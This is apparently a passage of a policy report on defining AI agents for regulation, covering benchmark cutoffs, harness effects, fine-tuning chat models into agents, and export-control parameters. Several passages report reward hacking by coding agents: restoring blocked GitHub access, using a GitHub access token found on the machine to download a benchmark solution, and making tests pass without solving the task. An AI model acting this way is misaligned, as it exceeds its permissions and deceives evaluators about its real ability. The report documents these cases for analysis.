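A coding-agent variant may seem narrow, since its job is to change software and its output is a set of edits that a person can read and test before using. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) supports the claim that such output can be checked. It describes studies in which open-weight models were given programming jobs and their code was checked independently. In the first study, 26 of 30 trials succeeded. A later study, under stricter conditions, produced 11 verified contributions in 45 sessions. The paper reports that a persuasive explanation from the model did not show that the work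 was sound, so the checks were necessary.

An agent's edits do not show everything it did to produce them, however. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-Coder-Next's software specialist learned to look up the original fixes for its tasks. The team had already removed the projects' links to GitHub, but the agent restored them or downloaded the history by other means. To a reviewer who saw only the edits, the result might have looked like a correct repair. Agents need the internet to install packages and read documentation, so instead of cutting it off, the team blocked commands that contained both a repository's address and a network tool. Manual checks then showed that the cheating had effectively stopped. The block was part of the harness, so people who download the weights can run the model without that protection.

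Coding-agent models can also perform well outside coding. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 87.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost the same as the 87.9% of Qwen3-Next, the general model from the same base. On a 2025 mathematics competition, it scored 83.1%, against 69.6% for Qwen3-Next. KAT-Coder-V2 scored 93.9 on a test of customer service for a telephone company, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6. That result partly reflects Kuaishou's decision to add general training, and a developer could train a narrower model. But Xiaomi found that code training improves other skills, which suggests that leaving out the general data might not be enough to keep a capable coding agent narrow.

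The argument that coding agents are narrow is stronger for a particular installation, where a company can confine the agent to one project in a sandbox without network access and have a programmer approve every change. An exemption for coding agents could reasonably depend on such conditions, but it would then apply to operators rather than models.

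## Benchmark scores as a cutoff

A benchmark score is more direct evidence that a model can work as an agent than a coding label or a chat template, because it comes from giving the model tasks and checking the results. A regulator could choose an agent benchmark, set a cutoff such as 50%, and classify every model that scores at or above it as an agent, whatever its developer calls it.

### What the tests measure

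Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the agent gets the issue description and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests. It passes if its changes make the tests for that issue succeed without breaking any others. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, which often require changes to several files. Its original public set had 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026).

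Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks cover a wider range of work, such as recovering a damaged database, and a program checks the result.

The τ-bench family tests customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had a language model play a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to read and change a database, under a written policy. Its reward is

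r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome, r_output is 1 if the agent gave the customer all the required information, and each is otherwise 0. An agent can therefore pass while breaking the policy, for example by processing a return that the customer never confirmed. *FraudBench* (2026) describes a later version, τ²-bench, in which the customer can act through tools too. The banking test that appears in results tables as τ³-Banking comes from Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*. It has 97 tasks and about 700 internal documents, and the agent has to discover some of its tools by reading them.

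Yao and colleagues also proposed a stricter way to count successes. The usual measure for repeated attempts, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while their pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solved a task in c of n attempts, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For an agent that succeeded three times out of four, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%, and pass@2 is 100%. The choice matters in practice. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

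BFCL mostly tests smaller units of work. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* describes a way to check the structure of a function call without running it. Version 4 adds web search and memory. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the test, gives these agentic tasks 40% of the overall score and multi-turn tasks 30%. The remaining 30% covers simpler calls and a check for hallucinated calls. A model with full marks on that 30% would need only about 29% on the agentic and multi-turn tasks combined to reach an overall score of 50.

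BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check (*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025).

### Four small models and a line at 50

*K2-Horizon* compares its 7-billion-parameter model with three other open-weight models of similar size. A cutoff of 50 would classify them as follows:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | BFCL v4 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
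|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 7B | 72.4, pass | 67.0, pass | 44.6, fail | 72.7, pass |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50.8, pass | 65.7, pass | 29.2, fail | 65.6, pass |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 47.7, fail | 48.4, fail | 18.4, fail | 73.2, pass |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.6, fail | 60.5, pass | 27.3, fail | 72.0, pass |

Depending on the test, none, two, three, or all four of these models count as agents. LiveCodeBench is the easiest to rule out as a marker because its programming problems only require the model to write a solution, with no agent loop. Granite also has the highest score on it despite failing the other three tests.

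Gemma is the model that does well on BFCL but poorly on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that it writes function calls well but repairs software projects poorly. SWE-bench Verified is probably closer to what a tool-only rule is meant to catch, because the agent has to plan and correct its own work over many steps. But a model could be good at web research or office work and still do badly on Python repairs.

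Qwen and Granite are on opposite sides of the SWE-bench cutoff, but their scores differ by only about 16 problems out of 500. If the 500 problems are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Both models are within about one standard error of the cutoff, so a different sample could easily have put them on the same side.

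Size would not be a good substitute for testing. K2-Horizon 3.7B scores 65.6 on SWE-bench Verified, more than twice Gemma 4 12B's score, while Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which is about the same size as K2-Horizon, scores 1.8. Even within one family, the larger model can do worse. Granite 4.2 3B passes BFCL at 50.8, while the 8B version fails at 48.4.

A cutoff of 50 would also be stricter on some tests than on others. On τ³-Banking, no model in *K2-Horizon*'s comparisons reached 50, including the closed model Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 37.3. The best result Shi and colleagues obtained in March 2026 was 25.5%. A regulator would have to choose a separate cutoff for each test, and the tests don't define a score at which a tool becomes an agent.

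### The same weights with different scores

Dan and colleagues measured the effect of the harness by running three open-weight models in three harnesses on the 642 tasks of their revised SWE-Bench Pro. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool for shell commands and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
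|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness barely changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling's scores differed by up to 7.5 points between harnesses. A cutoff of 90 would classify Inkling as agent-trained only when it is run in OpenCode.

Older models' scores sometimes varied more between harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% with a harness that had more tools, though the comparison is not fully controlled. A developer's own harness doesn't always produce the highest score. On the 53 tasks of *SWE-Serve* (2026), which involve software for serving AI models, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% with Anthropic's Claude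 Code.

Published scores need careful reading because they can differ by source, even for the same model. GLM-5.2 scores 77.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *K2-Horizon*, 81.0 in DeepSeek's model card for the August 2026 release of V4-Pro (reproduced by FriendliAI), and 82.7 in Moonshot AI's card for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI used the best score it could find across harnesses for each competing model. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, *K2-Horizon* gives GLM-5.2 a score of 26.2, while both model cards give it 12.9. Different versions of the test may explain some of that gap, but if a regulator set a cutoff between those two scores, GLM-5.2 would fall above or below it depending on which source the regulator used.

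The *inference budget*, the amount of computation a model may use on each task, can affect scores even more than the harness. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they think. In *K2-Horizon*'s tables, the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna scores 53.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at medium effort and 80.9 at maximum effort, a larger difference than any of the harness effects above. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have similar settings, so anyone defining a cutoff would have to specify which effort level counts.

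A low score can also result from poor *elicitation*, where the test set-up fails to bring out an ability the model has. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) studied this with machine-learning competitions. In one condition, the model worked through a chat interface. It received a description of the task and the data, wrote a complete program, and got the error message if the program crashed. In the other, the same model could explore the files, run code and debug it. The time limit was six hours in both conditions.

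Moving from chat to the agent environment had the largest effect that Brilliantov and colleagues measured, and it helped even the weaker Gemma 4 models. More complex setups, such as elaborate search strategies or teams of agents, added no significant gain. GLM-5.2 earned a medal in 62.5% of competitions when run in one long agent session, compared with 47.1% in the best specialised harness they tested. A regulator may therefore need only a simple harness to elicit most of what a strong model can do.

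It is less clear how to elicit the abilities of weaker models, which are the ones likely to be near a cutoff. One specialised harness did slightly better than the simple session with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, but the difference was within the margin of error. In *HarnessX* (2026), by contrast, revising the harness improved results on SWE-bench Verified only for models strong enough to act on the revisions. Simple formatting faults can also hide ability, as the mismatched template and parser did in Wang and Sang's tests. A score below the cutoff may therefore reflect only the set-up, although a score above it is fairly good evidence of ability if it was achieved without cheating.

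### Scores that models did not earn

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public projects, and developers train models on public code. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so after seeing only a problem's ID.

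These results prove that the models had seen some of the test, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. One clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems (6.2% of the test) that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. This kind of memory is useful in real programming, but a model without it could be just as good an agent and still score lower.

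Faulty tests cause errors in the opposite direction by lowering scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. An agent that solved all the benchmark's problems except those would score about 84%.

Agents can also obtain answers during the test, a form of *reward hacking*. The audit that lowered the Terminal-Bench score of K2-Horizon's largest model from 70.2% to 66.9% would change the model's class if the line were at 70. The 24 flagged attempts came from only 10 of the 89 tasks:

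| What the agent did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in a setup file | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the original software project | 5 |
| Used correct results visible in the files it was given | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
| Made the tests pass without solving the task | 2 |

In one attempt, the agent had to recover a database from an encrypted log, but the database program deleted the log when the agent opened it. The agent found a GitHub access token on the machine, used it to locate the task in the benchmark's public repository, and downloaded the solution and another copy of the log. It then recovered the database.

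The effect can be much larger on other tests. Before Dan and colleagues cut off internet access in SWE-Bench Pro, a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

Whether a regulator should subtract such successes from a model's score depends on what the cutoff is for. They are poor evidence that the model can program, but an agent that loses its input, finds a credential and tracks down a replacement has pursued a goal over many steps without supervision. A tool-only rule is supposed to restrict that behaviour, so excluding these successes could make the model look less agentic than it is.

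### Withdrawn and saturated tests

A legal cutoff has to refer to a particular test, and agent tests have not lasted long. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and noted that frontier models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

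Dan and colleagues published a revision in October that repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Of the eleven systems they tested, the best solves 99.4% of the remaining tasks and the weakest solves 87.2%, so a cutoff of 50% would not separate any of them. Even on a subset of 51 hard tasks, the lowest score is 52.9%.

Revising a benchmark can change a model's classification. *K2-Horizon* lists Inkling at 43.1 on the old SWE-Bench Pro, and Dan and colleagues report 89.9 on the new version, both without internet access and at the same effort setting. Discarding tasks explains little of the increase, because even if Inkling had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to about 49. The rest must come from the repairs and from differences in how the two teams ran the test. In one repaired task, the old grading program had rejected correct solutions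 because it could not add its tests to a file that the agent had also edited.

### Why a fixed cutoff drifts

More models will pass a fixed cutoff as models improve, as they should under a rule meant to cover capable models. K2-Horizon 3.7B scores 65.6 on SWE-bench Verified, above the 52.8 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores with the same minimal harness, and a regulator may reasonably want to treat it according to that score. A fixed cutoff is a problem when a model crosses it without any change to its weights.

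A benchmark score measures the model and the harness together. When engineers build a harness that recovers from more errors or gives the model better tools, a model that used to score 48 may score 55. If the cutoff falls between those scores, a model that was legally a tool at release would become an agent after copies were already on other people's machines. A regulator could avoid this by specifying the harness in the rule, but the test would then understate what people can do with the model in newer harnesses.

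Harness updates do not raise scores steadily, however. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* reports results for one open-weight Qwen model in 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness, on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Its success rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend, and one of the best results came from an early release. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each release had only 100 runs. Still, a 30% cutoff would have classified the same weights differently depending on the release. Average token use per task rose by more than 70% between the earliest and latest releases, without a matching improvement in results. Drift is therefore more likely to come from large changes, such as the move from a chat interface to an agent environment, than from routine updates.

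One remedy would be to set the cutoff relative to a reference model and test both models in the same harness. This would cancel out improvements that help all models equally, but harnesses affect some models more than others. In Dan and colleagues' results, Inkling is 4.8 points behind GLM-5.3 in OpenCode and 12.5 points behind it in Pi.

### Direct evidence at a high price

Despite these errors, scores have a large advantage over the other markers because they measure capability directly and do not depend on labels or disclosure. A suitable test would identify Kimi K3 as an agent even though its template file is missing, and would do the same for the two K2-Horizon models that had no reinforcement learning. It could also have supplied the evidence about Trinity-Large-Preview that its model card left out.

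Many of the errors also matter only for models near the cutoff. Changing the harness or removing dishonest successes typically moves a score by a few points, far less than the gap between K2-Horizon 3.7B's 65.6 and Nemotron 3 Nano's 1.8. A broken parser could cause a gap that large, but an inspector who saw a score close to zero would know to check for one. If the regulator ran the tests itself, with a competent harness and a generous budget, it could probably classify most models correctly and treat those near the cutoff as uncertain. It could not leave the testing to developers, because they would have a reason to choose a low effort setting or a weak harness if a high score brought restrictions.

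As with time horizons, the number of derivative models makes a cutoff hard to apply. On the revised SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3 used about 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the harness where it used the fewest, and GLM-5.3 used at least 3.5 million in all three harnesses. One pass through the test therefore takes about 0.8 billion tokens for Kimi K3 and more than 2 billion for GLM-5.3. Brilliantov and colleagues note that three 24-hour attempts at each of the 75 competitions in their benchmark take thousands of GPU-hours.

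Smaller samples would make testing cheaper. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses 120 BrowseComp questions instead of 1,266 because the full test costs too much for many academic laboratories. With 50 SWE-bench problems, the standard error is about 7 points for scores near 50%. A sample that size can separate K2-Horizon 7B from Gemma 4 12B, but not Qwen3.5 9B from Granite 4.2 8B. A regulator could screen models with a short test and run the full one only on those near the cutoff, but someone would still have to get each derivative running in a working harness.

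A benchmark score applies only to one set of weights, in one harness, on one date, so testing only the parent model would save more effort but could misclassify models derived from it. Dan and colleagues report their results by "system", meaning a combination of model, effort setting and harness. New weights can change the result even when the name and architecture stay almost the same. DeepSeek's model card lists a score of 12.8 for the preview version of V4-Pro on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, and 62.7 for the official release of August 2026. An inspector who applied the preview's score to the official release would have classified one of the strongest open-weight agents as a tool.

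## Turning a chat model into an agent after release

A classification is useful only while the model stays in its class. DeepSeek moved V4-Pro across a plausible cutoff by releasing new weights, and anyone who downloads a model can change their own copy in the same way. The argument against sorting models at release has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone with a copy of a model can change its weights.
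2. Methods and data for training agents are public.
3. Using them costs little compared with pre-training.
4. They turn ordinary chat models into capable agents.
5. "Chat model" therefore describes the current state of a set of weights, not a permanent kind.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook, and the evidence for it is the most mixed.

### What a harness adds by itself

A person can run a chat model as an agent without changing its weights, by putting it in a loop with tools. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, measured how much the result depends on the harness. They tested Alibaba's general reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on ClawEval, a set of everyday tasks such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. They then trained it on agent tasks and tested it again. These are the success rates on a single attempt:

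| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 26.1% | 45.1% | 19.0 |
| ZeroClaw | 32.5% | 48.5% | 16.0 |
| OpenClaw | 11.4% | 20.9% | 9.5 |
| Codex | 12.2% | 32.5% | 20.3 |

Moving the original model from OpenClaw to ZeroClaw, a lighter version of the same program, added 21.1 points, more than training added in any single harness. The original model in ZeroClaw did as well as the trained model in Codex. Part of the gap between harnesses comes from the test setup, because ZeroClaw and the ReAct loop accept a benchmark's own tools directly, while the researchers had to describe them in separate files for OpenClaw and Codex.

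The total improvement doesn't divide neatly between harness and training. The best result in the table is 37.1 points above the worst. The harness accounts for 21.1 of those points if the user changes it first, but 27.6 if training comes first. A good harness also seems to help more when the model is a better agent. When Brilliantov and colleagues replaced a chat interface with a coding environment, the official DeepSeek-V4 models improved more than the weaker preview versions.

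A badly matched harness can also inflate the apparent benefit of fine-tuning. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from the Terminus-2 harness. In that harness, its score on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 5.3% to 24.3%. When they took each model's best score across several harnesses, the original model scored 13.2% and the tuned one 22.7%. The gain fell from 19 points to 9.5, although the two comparisons may not use exactly the same problems.

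### Access to weights, recipes and data

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights normally takes several times as much memory as running it, but academic teams still fine-tune large models. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, reduced the memory requirement to that of running the model. Their method makes G random changes to the weights, runs an agent with each changed version and scores the results. It then updates the weights θ to

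θ + (α/G) Σ_i R_i ε_i,

where ε_i is the i-th random change, R_i is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeded the average, and α sets the size of the update. Changes that helped therefore pull the weights towards themselves. The software can recreate each ε_i from a short random seed, so it doesn't have to store billions of extra numbers. The saving is in memory, not in agent runs, since the team used 32 changed versions per update in its Sudoku experiments.

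This method raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on WebArena-Lite, a set of web-browsing tasks, from 29.5% to 36.2%. A technique that only rewrote the agent's instructions reached 33.9% with the original weights, so someone who cannot fine-tune the model could still get about two-thirds of the gain by changing the prompt.

Support for the second premise has grown since 2023. *AgentTuning* (2023) was an early attempt to fine-tune open models for general agent skills, when models such as Llama 2 were far behind GPT-4 as agents.

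At first, there were few successful runs for models to imitate. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) collected 491 by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt software repairs. GPT-4o solved only 4.55% of the tasks in one pass over the full set. *R2E-Gym* (2025) used 3,321 runs and *SWE-smith* (2025) used 5,016. All three teams fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and their best-known models scored 20.6%, 34.4% and 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. These results are good evidence that a chat model can be turned into an agent, because the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Coder is a chat model for code. They don't isolate the effect of the amount of data, since the harnesses and tasks also differed.

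By 2026, researchers could collect good trajectories from open-weight models. Raoof and colleagues used GLM-4.7 as the teacher, Yu and colleagues used MiniMax-M2.5, and *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) used Kimi K3. Restricting access to closed models would therefore not have prevented these conversions. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, and the closed GPT-5.3-Codex produced the weakest student despite scoring highest on the benchmarks itself. They also published their trajectories, software and trained models, so others can skip the collection step.

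### What conversion costs

Raoof and colleagues used 160 chip-hours on NVIDIA GH200s for each fine-tune of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories, which would cost $480 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Training made seven passes over a dataset of about 145 million tokens, or about a billion tokens in total. The K2-Horizon team pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. For models of equal size, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the fine-tune would need less than 0.01% of the compute of a pre-training run of that length.

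The main model, Qwen3-32B trained on 100,000 trajectories, had four times the parameters and ten times the data. With the same number of passes over the data, training it would have taken about 6,400 chip-hours, or $19,000. A reinforcement learning run on the 8-billion-parameter model used 24 older A100 chips for about 46 hours.

Finding the recipe took much more compute than using it. The team ran more than 100 experiments, which at 160 chip-hours each would total over 16,000 chip-hours. Someone who downloads the finished dataset doesn't have to repeat those experiments or the teacher's runs. The third premise therefore holds comfortably for models of this size when a suitable dataset already exists.

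### Scores before and after

The largest gain in software repair comes from *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on agent runs from a large collection of repair tasks. The table compares it with the other projects:

| Model | Added training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Software-repair runs | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0 | 64.0 |
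| Qwen3-32B | 100,000 trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | The same | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 892 trajectories, then 343 reinforcement learning tasks | ClawEval, success in all three runs | 14.3 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Runs on 11,884 tasks, then 1,954 reinforcement learning tasks | τ²-Bench | 26.2 | 62.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 78 trajectories | AgencyBench | 45.1 | 73.5 |

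With a cutoff of 50% on SWE-bench Verified, the first two models would change from tools to agents. Qwen3-32B also improved on tests that Raoof and colleagues had not used while developing the recipe. Its score rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on a test with medical records and from 9.3% to 44.0% on financial research. On Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test, it rose only from 28.9% to 32.4%.

The Qwen3-8B row seems to compare two models trained from the same base model, so it is not strictly a before-and-after comparison. Mao and colleagues report that they started from the base models, while the score of 26.2 appears to belong to Alibaba's finished release.

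LIMI's 78 examples are the most striking figure in the table, but they are weak evidence about chat models because Xiao and colleagues started with GLM-4.5, which Zhipu AI had already trained for agent work. The examples were long, averaging 42,400 tokens, and four doctoral students produced them with GPT-5. AgencyBench has only ten tasks. One is to build the board game Gomoku, and the paper's sample query is a very similar Gomoku project. On seven other tests, run without the command-line harness, the average score rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

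### Where conversion falls short

Many of the starting models had probably seen agent data already. Qwen3-8B got 90.2% of one set of simple function calls right before anyone converted it, so it could evidently use tools. Raoof and colleagues used only Qwen3 models and acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of the base model's pre-training. Their results show that people can greatly improve a weak agent, but are less informative about a model with no experience of tools.

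When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, its score on their 100 software problems fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. When they started from a version already trained to imitate agent runs, the score rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. People converting a weak model will therefore usually need agent runs for it to imitate as well as an environment for reinforcement learning.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the number of trajectories. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on 10,000 trajectories from each of 95 task sources. The model solved 32.3% of the software problems after training on SWE-smith tasks, but none after training on AgentTuning's operating-system tasks, which was worse than before fine-tuning. A chat model could therefore look hard to convert only because it was trained on an old dataset.

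As with Qwen3-Coder-Next, training in one harness carried over only weakly to others. Yu and colleagues trained a version of their model in ZeroClaw alone, which added 13.5 points there but only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three harnesses added 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex.

Fine-tuning can also damage existing skills. Mao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model was much better than Alibaba's release at long customer-service tasks, but worse at those simple function calls, scoring 77.9% compared with 90.2%. Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on 7,610 web-research examples lowered its score on τ²-Bench's shop tasks from 36.8% to 13.2%.

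A converted model that does well on short tasks may still do badly on long runs. Yu and colleagues found that error recovery remained the weakest of the skills they examined, even after reinforcement learning improved it. Small models also tend to get stuck in loops. Mao and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving no positive reward to turns that repeated actions without making progress.

Most users have little reason to convert a chat model while better agents are free to download. Mao and colleagues' version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 74.3 on τ²-Bench, compared with 81.2 for Alibaba's own release. A rule that restricted agents but exempted chat models would make conversion more attractive, at least to people who could no longer get an agent legally.

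### Distance to agent

These results suggest measuring how far a chat model is from being an agent by the cheapest known way of converting it. For a model M, the distance could be

D(M) = min { cost(r) : score(r(M)) ≥ s },

where r is any known method of changing the model, r(M) is the result and s is the cutoff on a named test in a named harness. Leaving the weights alone counts as a method with zero cost, so a model that already passes has a distance of zero.

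With a cutoff of 25% on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B has a distance of zero. With a cutoff of 50%, its distance is at most the roughly 6,400 chip-hours estimated above for Raoof and colleagues' fine-tune. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is also close, since fine-tuning raised its score well above 50%. GLM-4.5 needs no conversion, and Trinity-Large-Preview, which was trained on recorded coding runs, may need none.

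Some older or smaller models are probably much harder to turn into agents. Llama 2 Chat accepts 4,096 tokens, while the trajectories in one of Raoof and colleagues' datasets averaged about 14,700, so it would need a longer context window to learn from whole trajectories. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model in *SWE-smith* solved only 15.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 40.2% for the larger model, though the smaller model was also trained on fewer trajectories.

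A low starting score doesn't show that a model would be hard to turn into an agent. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama 4 Scout completed 0.6% of the ClawEval tasks in all three runs, and Mistral Small 3.1 completed 3.1%. But the coding agent Devstral came from the closely related Mistral Small 3. Llama 4 Scout might also be convertible, though how hard that would be is unknown.

The distance can also shrink while the base model's weights stay the same. In December 2024, SWE-Gym's fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 20.6%, far below a cutoff of 50%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* lists a 2025 model built on the same base, SWE-Mirror-LM-32B, at 52.2%. The two teams may have tested differently, but much of the improvement probably came from better training data. Published results therefore give only an upper limit on the distance, and a new dataset can lower that limit.

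A regulator could make the measure more stable by fine-tuning every model on the same 10,000 public trajectories, testing it before and after in the same several harnesses, and recording the change. This would be affordable for an 8-billion-parameter model, but not for thousands of derivatives or for a model the size of Kimi K3. The method would also favour models that resemble the ones used to develop the dataset, so a model built for a different tool format might seem harder to convert than it is.

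A model's distance from the 50% cutoff would be more useful for deciding which chat models to examine than as a legal boundary. A rule that treated every model within 10,000 chip-hours of the cutoff as an agent would cover Qwen3-32B and probably many other general models of that size released since 2025. The models still classed as tools would mostly be old, very small, or ones that nobody had yet tried to convert.

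## Export-control lists and other legal definitions by parameter

For decades, governments have separated restricted versions of a technology from ordinary ones, mostly through export law. A *dual-use list* covers goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses, and exporters generally need a licence to send a listed item abroad. About 40 states coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and some other jurisdictions, such as Hong Kong, use much the same entries.

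### How a list entry works

Entry 4A003(b) in the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers* is typical. It covers digital computers whose *adjusted peak performance* (APP), the defining parameter, exceeds a threshold of 70 weighted teraflops (WT).

Notes and exclusions adjust what the entry covers. A computer inside a larger machine takes that machine's status if it is essential to the machine but not its principal element. The calculation excludes processors that only run disks or displays, and does not add up separate computers on a local network. Another part of the entry covers circuit boards specially designed to combine processors beyond the limit, so an exporter can't avoid the threshold by shipping a large computer in pieces.

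A technical note gives the formula:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ,

where R_i is the peak number of 64-bit additions and multiplications that processor i can perform per second, in trillions. W_i is 0.9 for a vector processor, a supercomputer design that applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor.

NVIDIA's B200, a chip for AI data centres, performs 40 trillion of these operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. If it counts as a non-vector processor, its APP is 0.3 × 40 = 12 WT, well below the threshold. Eight B200s that share memory, as the note defines it, would total 96 WT and exceed the threshold.

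Sellers can do this calculation themselves, and Intel publishes APP values for its processors. But the calculation still requires some judgment. For the newest chip on its HGX page, NVIDIA lists 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second in hardware and 200 trillion by emulation, so the chip's APP is 9.9 or 60 WT depending on whether emulated operations count.

### Computers and the moving threshold

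The US export-control threshold for computers rose from 260 million to 2,000 million theoretical operations per second in 1998. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the old formula with adjusted peak performance (APP) and set the threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). Later lists raised it to 3, 29 and then 70 WT, 93 times the 2006 level. A single B200 GPU has 16 times the performance of the 2006 threshold.

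Besides being out of date, the old formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors had been built to do quickly for multimedia, so it overstated their scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. It also rated clusters of ordinary processors the same as vector supercomputers, although the bureau considered the vector machines more important for national security. Other proposals would have counted processors or included memory and connection speeds, but these raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

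Updating the thresholds was also a problem. A 1997 law required the president to report to Congress 60 days before changing the level for certain countries. The bureau admitted that while raising the main threshold, it had repeatedly overlooked a separate cutoff of 500 million operations in a rule about processing licence applications. In 2006 the threshold for a lower tier of controls was still at about the level of the Intel 386, a processor from 1985.

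The 2006 APP formula later became a poor guide to a different danger, AI, because it ignores arithmetic on short numbers and AI chips now do most of their work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. NVIDIA's B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic, yet its APP is only about 0.42 WT, almost 29 times lower than the B200's, because it has very little 64-bit capacity.

US regulators therefore use a different parameter for AI chips, *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. The B200 performs 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP at 4 bits is 10,000 × 4 = 40,000.

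### Encryption and its exceptions

For encryption, the parameter was key length. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find by trial as a 40-bit key. In the early 1990s, US companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys had no more than 40 bits. The limit then rose to 56 bits for many products. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

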